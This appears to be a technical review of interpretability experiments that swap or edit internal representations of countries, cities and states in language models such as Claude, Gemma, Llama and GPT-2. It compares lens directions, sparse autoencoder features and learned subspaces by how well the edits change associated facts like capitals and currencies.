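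A more elaborate rival explanation is that the France and Paris directions share a general direction for Frenchness, so their overlap is not an accident. Adding "is a country" to Frenchness would give France, and adding "is a capital" would give Paris, much like the parallelogram of France, Paris, Japan and Tokyo in the previous section. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model could work out in parallel that champagne is French and that the answer is a capital, then add the two without using France as a step towards Paris. A swap from France to China would replace Frenchness with Chineseness and still produce "Beijing".

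If this hypothesis is right, swapping Paris for Beijing should work about as well as swapping France for China in the same layers, because both pairs share the same general component. In Sonnet 4.5, the concept swap (such as France for China) was clearly more effective in the middle layers. Researchers who rebuilt the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, found a less consistent pattern, with the two swaps about equally effective on some prompts. The parallel explanation may therefore be right for some facts in some models.

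Arithmetic is a cleaner test, because a number has no fixed set of associated answers. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Sonnet 4.5 computes 21, then 42, then 49. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the model's top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7, rose sharply. If the direction for 63 contained a fixed answer, both swaps should have favoured that answer, so the later layers must have calculated with the new value. This shows that a swap can change the input to a later computation, though it does not prove that the later layers also look up currencies.

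Another experiment built the concept directions without the lens. For each of 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers collected other prompts that implied the same intermediate through different clues and asked different questions about it. They averaged the model's vectors over these prompts and subtracted the average over all the intermediates. Varying the clues and questions reduces the influence of any particular word or answer. But a vector for China can still contain the country's general associations, because every prompt about China shares them.

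They then split this vector into two parts: its best approximation as a sum of 25 J-lens directions with positive weights, and the remainder. The J-lens part accounted for roughly 10 to 15 percent of the vector's variance, yet swapping it alone produced the right new answer in 61 percent of trials, about the same as the 60 percent for ordinary J-lens directions. Swapping the remainder, which held most of the variance, succeeded in 28 percent.

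Even this 28 percent success rate depended mostly on the lens directions. Editing the remainder could cause later layers to write the new concept back into the lens part, so the researchers repeated the swap while holding the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, and the success rate fell to 6 percent. Most of an averaged country vector thus seems to do little to change the answers to two-hop questions. Steering with the whole vector still adds all of it, including any parts that might affect unrelated facts.

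### Where in the prompt the country matters

The Claude experiments edited every token at many layers, so they do not show where the model reads the country. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) edited one token at one layer in Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers. Each prompt listed five countries with their capitals, then a sixth country, such as France, whose capital the model had to supply. To swap countries, they removed the old country's component and added twice as much of the new country's component, a strength of 2.

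At layer 20, the best layer for this edit, the J-lens swap made the model name the new country's capital for 73 of 100 country pairs. A swap along logit-lens directions at the same layer succeeded for 2 pairs, and a random edit of the same size succeeded for none. When the J-lens swap failed, the model kept its original answer.

To estimate an upper limit, Zahedi and colleagues used an interchange intervention: they ran the same prompt with the new country's name and copied the whole vector at that token into the original run. This succeeded for 99 percent of pairs. Swapping only the directions is a much smaller edit, changing the vector by 1 to 5 percent of its length, so the model probably holds some information about the country along other directions.

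Both edits stopped working after layer 21 or 22. For example, replacing the vector at "Russia" with the one from a prompt about Japan produced "Tokyo" at every layer up to 21, but "Moscow" from layer 22 onwards. By then, the relevant information had already passed from the country's token to later tokens. An edit to the name could therefore fail because it came too late, even if its direction were perfect.

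Zahedi and colleagues also tested two-hop questions of the form "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", an example from earlier work with learned features. They edited only the questions Gemma answered correctly, which were 25 of the 46 about US cities and 30 of the 51 about cities elsewhere. In this test, they swapped the state or country at the city's token with a strength of 4, for instance replacing Texas with California at "Dallas".

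| Edit in Gemma-3-4B | Country to capital | US city to state capital | World city to national capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens swap of the country or state | 73% | 92% | 98% |
| Logit-lens swap of the same concept | 2% | 38% | 25% |
| J-lens swap of the city itself | – | 65% | 85% |

The two-hop swaps did better than the swaps on named countries, perhaps partly because they were stronger. They also did better than replacing the city, even though replacing Dallas with Oakland should also change the state from Texas to California. This suggests that the model gets the state from the city's token, where earlier layers have already computed it.

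The same swap had a very different effect at the last token of the prompt. The lens shows "Texas" there too, from layer 23, but the swap produced the new capital for at most 8 percent of the US pairs and 22 percent of the world pairs. On the Dallas question, replacing Texas with California made the model output "California" rather than "Sacramento". An edit at the last token feeds almost directly into the output, so if the California direction had included much of "Sacramento", the capital should have appeared. This suggests that the change to "Sacramento" in the earlier experiment required further computation.

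The order in which words became readable was a poor guide to what the model used. Swapping the country at the city's token changed the answer for 98 percent of pairs, even though the lens showed the capital at the last token no later than the country for 77 percent of the cities outside the United States. A memorised direct link from city to capital would produce that order.

These results apply to one fairly small model, and the only associated fact Zahedi and colleagues tested for countries was the capital. The same swap almost never worked on antonyms or on translations from English to French. The J-lens could not identify those words from their own vectors until late in the model, and words with more dictionary senses did worse. A country's name has one main meaning and ranked first or second at its own token from layer 1. In Claude, too, countries stood out most clearly along their own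 directions before any edit. Results on countries therefore probably overstate how well swaps work for other concepts.

### Names that take several tokens

The J-lens gives one direction per token, so it has none for a country such as New Zealand if the model splits the name into two tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposes a template lens for these cases. Claude writes short passages that lead up to a word without using it, and the researchers average the model's vectors at the point where the word would come next. They then subtract the average for all other words and correct for features that vary together. When they replaced the resulting direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the model answered "German" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping the directions for the first fragments of the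 two names, "tch" and "beeth", did not produce this change.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* uses a quicker method. It places the concept in a fixed prompt with an instruction to keep it in mind, followed by a statement that the capital of France is Paris. The researchers record the vectors over that statement and subtract the average for each position. The resulting vectors represent the information about the concept that remains while the model processes unrelated text.

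They tested these directions with 2,400 swaps on each of five open models. One prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so the model has to infer a black hole before it can answer "event horizon". A swap counted as clean if the answer for the new concept entered the model's ten most likely words and the original answer dropped out of them. This criterion is easier to meet than making the new answer the most likely word, so the rates below are not comparable with those for Claude.

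| Model | Full swap | Adding only | Deleting only | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2% | 22.2% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.2% | 31.8% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.9% | 24.8% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15.7% | 6.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.0% | 54.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Adding the new concept alone produced most of the full swap's effect, and in the largest model it worked nearly as well. But it left the original answer in the top ten more often, in 39 percent of trials on Llama-3.1-8B compared with 17 percent after a full swap. Deleting the old concept alone almost never brought in the new answer, as expected, but it removed the original from the top ten in well over half of the trials. Random directions rarely did either. Many of the original answers therefore depended on the old concept's direction, and adding the new one was often enough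 to produce a different answer.

### Facts that do not follow the swap

Some uses of a concept stay the same even when its associated facts change. The clearest case comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Claude read a Spanish passage that never mentioned "Spanish". The researchers swapped the Spanish direction for the French one at the tokens of the accompanying question. The model then answered "French" when asked for the passage's language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. Its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer for the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc.

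The currency is the most informative of these about associated facts, because languages don't have currencies. The model has to connect French to the franc through a country, or at least through a strong association with one, so the swap changed a fact two steps away from the concept the researchers edited.

But when they asked Claude to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence in the middle of the Spanish text, although the swap should have made French the expected language. The results were similar across eight passages. They could read the word "Spanish" with the lens about equally often in every task, so they could not tell from its presence alone whether the model was using it.

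The researchers conclude that the model uses the lens directions for explicit answers and flexible inferences, but other representations for well-practised skills such as continuing a text. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation, because the swap covered the tokens of the question but left the Spanish words of the passage in place. The model could have copied its language directly from those words, without using any concept of Spanish. Under either explanation, a swap can change every fact the model states about a language without changing its use of that language. By analogy, a model that answers "Beijing" after a swap from France to China might still continue a French text in French.

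A related experiment removed a concept's direction instead of replacing it, using prompts that implied the concept without naming it. For example, after a sentence that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, researchers asked the model to name either the country or a different one. Across 63 such items, removing the direction in the earlier part of the middle layers barely affected the model's ability to name the implied concept. But when the model had to avoid the concept, it mistakenly gave it about five times as often as before. Removing the direction in later layers made the model less likely to say the word under both instructions. Whether the model needs the France direction to answer correctly can therefore depend on the question and on which layers are edited.

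The main Claude test does not show whether a swap leaves unrelated facts, such as the boiling point of water, unchanged, because all 16 questions asked about the concept that the researchers swapped. A swap should have little effect on a prompt that mentions neither France nor China. The prompt's vectors should contain similar, small amounts of both directions, and exchanging two nearly equal amounts changes almost nothing. Plain addition lacks this protection because it adds the same amount of the China direction to every prompt. A demanding test of the swap would mention France in the prompt but ask an unrelated question, such as at what temperature water boils in a kitchen in Paris.

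In a broader edit in the same study, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero. Scores stayed close to normal on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on questions whose answers appear in an accompanying text. But on TriviaQA, where the model has to recall facts without a list of options, the edited Sonnet 4.5 scored well below the unedited Haiku 4.5. The edit impaired the model's ability to produce correct facts much more than its ability to recognise them, so a multiple-choice test could miss damage to unrelated facts that an open question would reveal.

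## Interventions on learned country features

The Jacobian lens starts from a word, so its direction for China makes "China" more likely. Researchers can also train a second network to find directions without choosing the words first, and then work out what each direction represents. They usually find several directions per country. Some respond to the country itself, while others only promote an output word such as "Beijing". Editing them separately can show which kind an answer depends on.

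### Sparse features and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a model's vector from a few entries in a long list of directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is the feature's activation, and b is a constant. Training encourages almost all activations to be zero on any given token. A feature that is active only on passages about China may represent the concept of China. Researchers can delete it by setting its activation to zero, or amplify it by raising the activation, which adds more of d_i to the vector. *RAVEL* also scores such features.

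A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it predicts what an MLP adds to the residual stream, so its features describe a step in the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, reached its answers. They replaced the model's MLPs with the transcoder, kept the attention patterns from the original run, and added error terms for whatever the transcoder missed. This simplified model let them calculate how much each feature directly contributed to each later one. An attribution graph shows these contributions as links between the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible answers.

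To find the features that contribute to an answer, researchers start from the answer's score and follow the links backwards, adding up the contributions along every path. They discard features with little influence and group the rest by meaning. The resulting graph describes the simplified model, so researchers still have to check it by editing the features in the real model. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs informative for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present are successes.

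### Replacing Texas with other places

For example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Together, these Texas and capital features raise the score of "Austin". Dallas also links directly to "Austin", so the model appears to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

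Lindsey and colleagues tested these groups by setting their activations to negative multiples of the original values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. The model then named other states' capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia, British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire produced "Atlanta", "Victoria", "Beijing" and "Constantinople". The model could therefore name the capital of a province, a country or an ancient empire even though the prompt still referred to a state. Some replacements needed a stronger intervention, but only when the new place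 was not a US state. The researchers suggest that features for such places may fit less naturally into a computation that normally handles states.

These swaps show that the answer depends on an intermediate representation of a place, but they test only one associated fact. The China features also came from a prompt that asked for a capital, so they could partly promote "Beijing" directly. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by grouping features that promote a particular answer separately from those that represent the place. Asking about the currency after the same edit would have tested this further.

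Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, wrote 100 two-hop questions for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with 50 US states and 50 countries as the unstated middle step. To look for features representing that step, they had another language model group the features in each question's attribution graph. It found a group for the correct state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two of the other three, a person found relevant features that the automated method had missed.

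Deleting the place features lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it, including on questions the model had originally answered incorrectly. On some of those questions, the model may have identified the right country but represented it too weakly to produce the answer. However, changing how strongly the model represents the right country does not test what happens when another country replaces it.

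### Capitals, currencies and languages

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* tests associated facts more broadly, also on Gemma 2 2B. The researchers asked the model for the capital, currency and language of ten countries, and it answered every question correctly without editing. They used sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer.

For each prompt, the researchers kept the five most active features at every token and linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt. They discarded features active on more than 1 percent of tokens in ordinary text, because these are usually too general to represent a country. The remaining features formed separate connected groups. Deleting each group in turn showed which ones affected the answer.

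Deleting a country's group of features while the model answered a question about that country's capital made it name capitals of other countries. For example, removing the China features changed the most likely answer from "Beijing" to "Madrid", followed by "Warsaw" and "Rome". The China groups from the capital and currency questions were identical. For each country, the researchers kept only the features shared by its groups from all three questions. A feature that only promoted "Beijing" would be unlikely to be kept, since a question about currency should not activate it.

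They also found groups for relations, the kinds of fact a question can ask for. To change the country, they deleted the original country's group and amplified the new one. They changed the relation the same way, so that a prompt about China's language could produce its currency. Combined steering changed both the country and the relation. The table gives the percentage of successful trials for each kind of fact the edited model should have supplied.

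| What changed | Capital | Currency | Language | Average | Average using one feature per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 98 | 93 | 96 | 96 | 83 |
| Relation | 100 | 85 | 95 | 93 | 83 |
| Both | 100 | 77 | 93 | 90 | 75 |

The edits changed the currency to match the new country almost as often as they changed the capital. If all three figures in the first row come from the same country pairs and edits, then all three facts changed correctly for at least 87 percent of the pairs, because the failure rates add up to only 13 percent. This is strong evidence that the model uses something in the country groups to answer several kinds of question.

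The rates probably overstate how well an automatic version would work, because the researchers hand-picked the groups whose deletion had the most predictable effect. They did test the groups on questions worded differently from the prompts used to find them. But all of these prompts named the country, so the experiment did not test whether the groups also work when the model has to infer it.

Without editing, the model assigned 85 percent probability to "Abuja" as Nigeria's capital and 11 percent to "Lagos". Deleting the capital relation reduced "Abuja" to 3.4 percent and made "Lagos" the most likely answer, at 17 percent. Lagos is Nigeria's largest city and was its capital until 1991. The Nigeria features therefore seem to raise the probability of Nigerian cities in general, while the relation features help the model select the capital.

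Combined steering also weakened the model's distinction between Abuja and Lagos. When the researchers changed a question about China's currency into one about Nigeria's capital, the model gave "Abuja" a probability of 70 percent and "Lagos" 25 percent. The edit succeeded, but Lagos received more than twice its usual probability, which the success rate alone doesn't show. The result also fits Chughtai and colleagues' account of factual recall, in which the subject and the question contribute separately to the answer.

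Deleting the country-fact groups had only small effects on other tasks. Accuracy stayed at or near 100 percent on the other country questions and on verb transformations, and fell to 93 percent on word translations. These features therefore seem fairly specific. However, deleting a country is a milder test than inserting one, because amplified Nigeria features could push Nigerian words into answers where they don't belong.

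### Changing pounds to rupees

The main task in an April 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B was to give a country's currency from the name of one of its cities. The prompts had the form "Paris:EUR :: Tokyo:JPY :: Manchester:", which the model correctly completed with GBP, the code for the British pound. The experiment covered six British and six Indian cities.

The experimenter found the country features by building attribution graphs for Manchester and Mumbai and looking for features whose automatic labels mentioned the city's country. The search focused on later layers at the final token, the colon after the city name. It produced four features for India, in layers 18 to 21, and three for the United Kingdom, in layers 18 to 23. Each set was active on its own country's cities and inactive on the other's.

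Reversing a country's features made the model output USD or EUR. It still produced a currency code, as the prompt required, but it had apparently lost the information needed to choose the right one.

To replace the United Kingdom with India, the experimenter recorded the India features' activations on the Mumbai prompt. The experimenter then ran the Manchester prompt with the India features set to twice their recorded activations and the UK features' activations multiplied by −2. The answer changed from GBP to INR, the code for the Indian rupee. The same method produced INR for the other British cities, and the reverse swap produced GBP for the Indian ones. Results were less clear when the original country's features were set to zero instead of multiplied by −2.

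This directly shows that features for a country can change which currency the model gives, even when the prompt names only a city. But the edit happened late and at the last token, so the India features might have raised the score of INR directly. The examples in the prompt had already made currency codes likely, so a general push towards words about India could have been enough to select INR. Removing the answer's output direction before the edit, as suggested earlier for the yen, would help test this.

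When Zahedi and colleagues edited the last token of the Dallas question, the model output "California" instead of the state's capital. The currency prompts may have prevented a similar error, because their examples made an answer such as "India" unlikely.

The experiment covered only two countries and one relation, and it didn't test any facts that the swap should have left unchanged. Early attempts with less well-represented countries failed. The model may have no distinct features for those countries, or it may spread the computation across more features than the method found. India and the United Kingdom were chosen because they were likely to have strong features, so the result is a poor guide to how often such swaps work in general.

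### Features for a place and features for a word

A feature's label can be misleading about what the feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that appeared to represent green and were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature was mainly involved in colour codes. When the question asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

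Country features could have similarly narrow uses. A set of features that changes GBP to INR might not change "pound" to "rupee", even if every feature in it is labeled "India". In ten groups of similar-looking features, a language model was modestly better at predicting which feature would change an answer when it was given information about which later features each one affects.

Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, classifies features by their activity on short, related prompts. A semantic feature responds to a concept or its name, such as Texas. A "Say-X" feature is most active on a word such as "is", just before the model outputs the answer. Birardi compared the Dallas prompt with the one about Oakland and found that 25 of 39 features kept their role. The average layer of these features was 6.3. The other 14, which included features for saying "Austin",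 had an average layer of 16.4.

Birardi concludes that early layers are general and later ones specialise in particular outputs. However, the two prompts are identical except for the city, so features that respond to shared words such as "capital" and "containing" would naturally carry over from one prompt to the other. The features for Texas and Dallas did not. The comparison is therefore better evidence for late output features than for a general early representation of places.

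Swaps between US states are a better test of what each kind of feature contributes. Birardi used prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and tried all 2,450 ordered pairs of the 50 states. The edits replaced features for the city, the state or the capital, or a combination of them. A swap counted as a hit if the new capital appeared in the model's continuation.

| Features replaced | Hits |
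|---|---|
| City | 8.3% |
| Capital | 19.8% |
| State | 24.1% |
| State and capital | 43.6% |
| City, state and capital | 31.5% |

Swapping the state features alone is the only direct test of whether changing the state changes the capital the model gives. Adding the capital features nearly doubled the success rate, to 43.6 percent, but some of these features directly promote the new capital's name. In a swap from Colorado to Michigan, for example, the edit amplified features for saying "Lansing" as well as those for Michigan. The higher rate therefore combines successful lookups with answers that the edit promoted directly.

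Adding the city features reduced the success rate, perhaps because they mostly represent the word the model has read. Searching for a better strength raised the rate for all three groups together to 43.1 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for random features. The highest rate, 72.8 percent, also followed a search for better strengths, but it counted a pair as successful if any combination of groups worked. A suitable edit therefore exists for most pairs, but a user would have to know which one to choose.

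The coactivation study reported a much higher rate, 98 percent, for capitals. Its prompts named the ten countries it tested, and its researchers selected the features by hand. Birardi's questions required the model to identify a state from a city, and an automated procedure selected the features. The difference suggests that steering is less reliable when the model has to infer the place, but the methods differ in too many ways to establish that this is the cause.

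Questions about books gave stronger evidence that changing an intermediate concept can change an associated fact. The model was given a character and had to name the author of the book. Replacing only the book features made the model name the new author for 63.3 percent of pairs, compared with 10 percent when only the author features were replaced. Replacing both raised the rate only to 66.7 percent.

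In other cases, the intervention changed a score but little else. For a question about a painter's first name, Birardi replaced features for Georges Seurat's *La Grande Jatte* with those for Claude Monet's *Water Lilies*. The trial counted as a hit, though Birardi describes it as one "in name only". "Claude" had already ranked third before the edit and reached only about 6 percent probability after it. "Georges" remained the dominant answer as the text continued.

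A swap from Utah to Iowa showed a similar problem. The new capital had the higher score at the first position, but the model then wrote about Utah and never named Des Moines. A researcher who recorded only the first score would have concluded that the capital had changed. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, the question asked for the founder, but amplifying the features labelled as the company made the model answer "Rift", the name of the company's headset. Those features represented the product more than the company.

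Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, edited the weights of Gemma-2-2B so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then compared attribution graphs for the same prompt before and after the edit to find features that distinguish Paris from Rome. Some of the features that changed concerned the history and geography of the two cities. A group of features that separates Paris from Rome can therefore carry many associations, and amplifying it may introduce several at once.

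The features that disappeared were mostly at the final token, in layers 15 to 25. This is where one would expect features that help output "Paris", although some could represent the city more generally. Changing a single feature rarely changed the answer. Across 24 edits to different facts, activating a selected group in the original model raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for a group of the same size chosen by influence alone. The method did no better than choosing by influence alone at lowering the old answer's score. Some of the apparent changes may be errors, because the transcoder came from the original model and described the edited one less accurately.

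### Facts attached to a country's name

In the coactivation study, eight of the ten country groups began in the first layer, while the relation groups were concentrated in the last quarter to half of the model. But some country groups, including China's, extended through nearly all the layers.

A country feature in the first layer probably represents the country's name rather than the country, because the vector there holds little beyond the current token's identity. Researchers can check this by inserting the name's tokens into unrelated text to see whether the feature activates. The model can still use such a feature to recall facts about the country, but not when the prompt implies the country without naming it.

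Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, trained models in which the link between names and stored facts is explicit. In many current transformers, an MLP multiplies two vectors computed from its input x, entry by entry, and passes the result through a final matrix. STEM replaces one of them with a fixed vector for the current token t:

ordinary: y = W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

STEM: y = W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ U[t])

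Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and SiLU is a smooth function that the MLP applies to each number. Every modified layer has its own table U, so the vector for "Spain" in a given layer is the same in every sentence, while the other factor in the product still depends on the context.

Sadhukhan and colleagues gave the model the prompt "The capital of Spain is" and replaced the Spain vector with the Germany vector in every modified layer, leaving the prompt text and the input embedding of "Spain" unchanged. The most likely answer changed from "Madrid" to "Berlin", and the highest probabilities closely matched those for a prompt about Germany.

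When the two names have different numbers of tokens, one can repeat or pad the new name's vectors, select some of them, or use their average in every position. Replacing "United States of America" with "Czech Republic" made the model write a paragraph about Prague that stayed on the new subject but contained mistakes. For example, the model wrote that the Charles Bridge links the Old Town to the Jewish Ghetto, but the bridge crosses the river to the Lesser Town. Replacing the United States with California produced a description of Sacramento, even though the prompt labelled the place as a country.

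These examples show that changing a name's vectors can be enough to redirect a model to another place's facts, but not that the vectors contain those facts. Sadhukhan and colleagues describe each vector as an address that selects information from the final matrix, W_down, which all tokens share. The Germany vector may therefore help the model find "Berlin" without containing it.

The demonstrations cover only capitals and descriptions of them, so they don't show whether the currency and language would also change. They do suggest a way to limit side effects. The model uses the vector for "Spain" only when the prompt contains that word, so replacing the vector cannot change its answer to a prompt that asks only about the boiling point of water.

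Replacing the vectors for a country's name can only affect prompts that contain the name. The prompt "The currency of the country where the Alhambra stands is" refers to Spain without naming it, so replacing the vectors for "Spain" would not change the model's answer. The Texas swap in Claude worked on a prompt that never mentioned Texas because it changed features that the model had activated after reading "Dallas".

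## Exchanging city and country representations between prompts

STEM gives each name one fixed vector per layer. In an ordinary transformer, the vector at a name depends on the rest of the prompt, so researchers use interchange interventions, which exchange the representations of two names between prompts. These interventions can test whether a model represents one attribute of a city, such as its country, separately from its others. A related method measures how much of the effect of replacing a name in one question carries over to a different question.

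### How RAVEL scores an edit

Huang and colleagues built their benchmark from pairs of prompts. The base prompt calls for one attribute of a city, as in "Paris is in the country of". The source prompt mentions another city, such as Tokyo. It may also call for an attribute, or it may just be a sentence from Wikipedia. The researchers run the model on both prompts and copy part of the vector at the last token of "Tokyo" into the base run, at the last token of "Paris".

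Each city has six attributes: country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The main experiments used Llama2-7B, an open model with 32 layers. They were limited to cities and question templates that the model handled well, which left 800 cities and 90 templates. The unedited model was right 97 percent of the time on these.

As in the first section, the cause score is the share of questions about the targeted attribute that get the source city's answer. The isolation score is the share of questions about the other attributes that keep the base city's answer, and the overall score is the average of the two.

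Suppose the edit should give Paris the country of Tokyo. The table lists the answers that count as correct.

| Question about Paris | Before the edit | Correct after the edit | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Japan | Cause |
| Language | French | French | Isolation |
| Continent | Europe | Europe | Isolation |
| Time zone | Europe/Paris | Europe/Paris | Isolation |
| Latitude | 49 | 49 | Isolation |
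| Longitude | 2 | 2 | Isolation |

If the edited model answered "Japan", "Japanese" and "Asia" but kept the time zone and coordinates of Paris, the edit would get 1 for cause and 3/5 for isolation, an overall score of 0.8. Copying the whole Tokyo vector might change all six answers, which would give 1 for cause, 0 for isolation and 0.5 overall. An edit with no effect would also score 0.5, with 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, so an overall score of about 0.5 is no better than leaving the model alone.

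### Learning which part of the vector to copy

The best results came from distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace for each attribute. It uses the interchange formula from the first section with a learned choice of the part to copy:

h′ = h + WᵀW(h* − h)

Here h is the vector at "Paris" and h* is the vector at "Tokyo". The rows of W are perpendicular unit vectors, and multiplying a vector by WᵀW keeps only the part that lies in the subspace they span. Training starts with random rows. For each pair of prompts, the researchers run the edited model, measure the probability of the source city's answer, and adjust W to raise it. The model's weights do not change.

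Ordinary DAS trains the edit only to change the target attribute. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version (MDAS), which also trains on questions about the other attributes and penalises the edit when the answers to those questions change.

For comparison, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on vectors from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences about cities. Its features come without labels, so they used a linear classifier to find the ones that best predicted each attribute, then copied those features' activations. Another method used a learned mask to select which individual entries of the vector, called neurons, to copy. The table gives results in percent for cities that did not appear in training.

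| Method | Country: cause | Country: isolation | Language: cause | Language: isolation | Score over all six attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 70.0 | 40.4 | 5.0 | 91.8 | 52.8 |
| Neurons, multi-task mask | 73.0 | 58.6 | 52.3 | 56.7 | 61.8 |
| DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 | 74.0 | 36.3 | 62.1 |
| MDAS | 65.6 | 82.7 | 51.7 | 86.4 | 73.4 |

The sparse autoencoder's edit changed the language in only 5 percent of cases, so its high isolation score for language mostly reflects how rarely the edit had any effect. Across all entity types in the benchmark, which also include Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations, the autoencoder scored 48.6 percent and MDAS 60.1 percent. Copying the whole vector scored 40.5 percent, which is worse than making no edit.

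DAS trained the edit only to change the country, and the other attributes kept their old values in just 30 percent of cases. MDAS also penalised changes to those attributes, which raised isolation to 83 percent but lowered cause from 84 to 66 percent. Without the penalty, an edit that changes a city's country usually changes other attributes of the city too, and preventing this makes the edit less effective. Choosing the subspace size involves the same trade-off, because larger subspaces generally raised cause and lowered isolation.

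The separation also depended on the layer. Editing the MDAS subspace for country could change the answer fairly often from layer 8, but isolation rose from about 0.5 at that layer to 0.8 at layer 16. Testing only layer 8 would therefore have greatly understated how well the attributes could be separated.

Editing a subspace from which an attribute can be read did not always change that attribute or leave the others intact. Linear classifiers predicted the country of an unseen city with 78 percent accuracy from the vectors at layer 7. But an edit based on the directions such classifiers use changed the country in only 56 percent of cases and preserved the other attributes in 38 percent. Pan and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting and steering directions for values.

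Huang and colleagues also tested MDAS on the same cities with question templates not used in training. The country still changed in 71 percent of cases, but the language changed in only 20 percent, down from 52 percent in the test with new cities. The learned language subspace thus seems to depend partly on how the question is worded.

### Country and continent in GPT-2

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, narrowed the test to two attributes, a city's country and its continent. GPT-2 small is an old and fairly weak model, so they put five worked examples in each prompt and kept only the 40 cities with single-token names whose country and continent it predicted correctly. They tried to change a city's country without changing its continent, and the reverse, using 1,600 pairs of prompts for each.

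With DAS at layer 1, the country changed in 94 percent of cases and the continent stayed the same in 93 percent. Copying selected neurons changed the country in 96 percent of cases but kept the continent the same in only 46 percent. OpenAI's sparse autoencoder, the best of four publicly available ones, scored 73 percent overall, close to the 71 percent for neurons. The other three scored between 43 and 59 percent. Overall scores at layer 5 were similar, with 94 percent for DAS, 73 for neurons and 70 for the best autoencoder.

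The autoencoders' reconstructions cause part of the problem. Editing a feature means replacing the model's vector with the autoencoder's approximation of it, and that approximation can lose facts even before the feature is changed. At layer 1, GPT-2 kept 95 percent of its knowledge of the cities with the OpenAI autoencoder's reconstructions. With the other three autoencoders, it kept 67, 56 and 1 percent.

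The high DAS scores show that DAS can find separate subspaces for the country and continent of these 40 cities. They are weaker evidence about cities in general, because Chaudhary and Geiger split the pairs at random, so the same cities appeared in training and testing. GPT-2 small's vectors have 768 numbers each, so a learned rotation could easily fit 40 cities individually. Pairs of cities on the same continent also pass the continent test automatically.

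### Why sparse features mix the attributes

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe in *SAEBench* how training can lead an autoencoder to mix country and continent. A city in India is also in Asia, so activating both an India feature and an Asia feature on its name is redundant, and training rewards using fewer features. The autoencoder may therefore learn an India feature that also represents Asia, and an Asia feature that stays off for Indian cities. Copying the India feature would then change the continent as well as the country, even if the model itself represented the two separately.

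Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 sparse autoencoders and scored them on eight measures, including a version of *RAVEL* limited to three attributes of cities and three of Nobel laureates. They trained a mask on 7,000 examples, half for cause and half for isolation, to select the features to copy. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, were among the best in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features per token. Scores also tended to improve with more than 400 active features. The researchers suggest that an autoencoder with few active features has to combine several concepts in each one.

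A learned subspace combined with a mask scored 0.87 in the same test, though it had more adjustable parameters and trained for ten passes over the data instead of two. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.717 for a sparse autoencoder at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B (0.698 for cause and 0.736 for isolation). The researchers first rescaled the model's vectors so that all directions varied equally. The autoencoder's score is clearly better than the roughly 0.5 for doing nothing, but well below that of the learned subspace.

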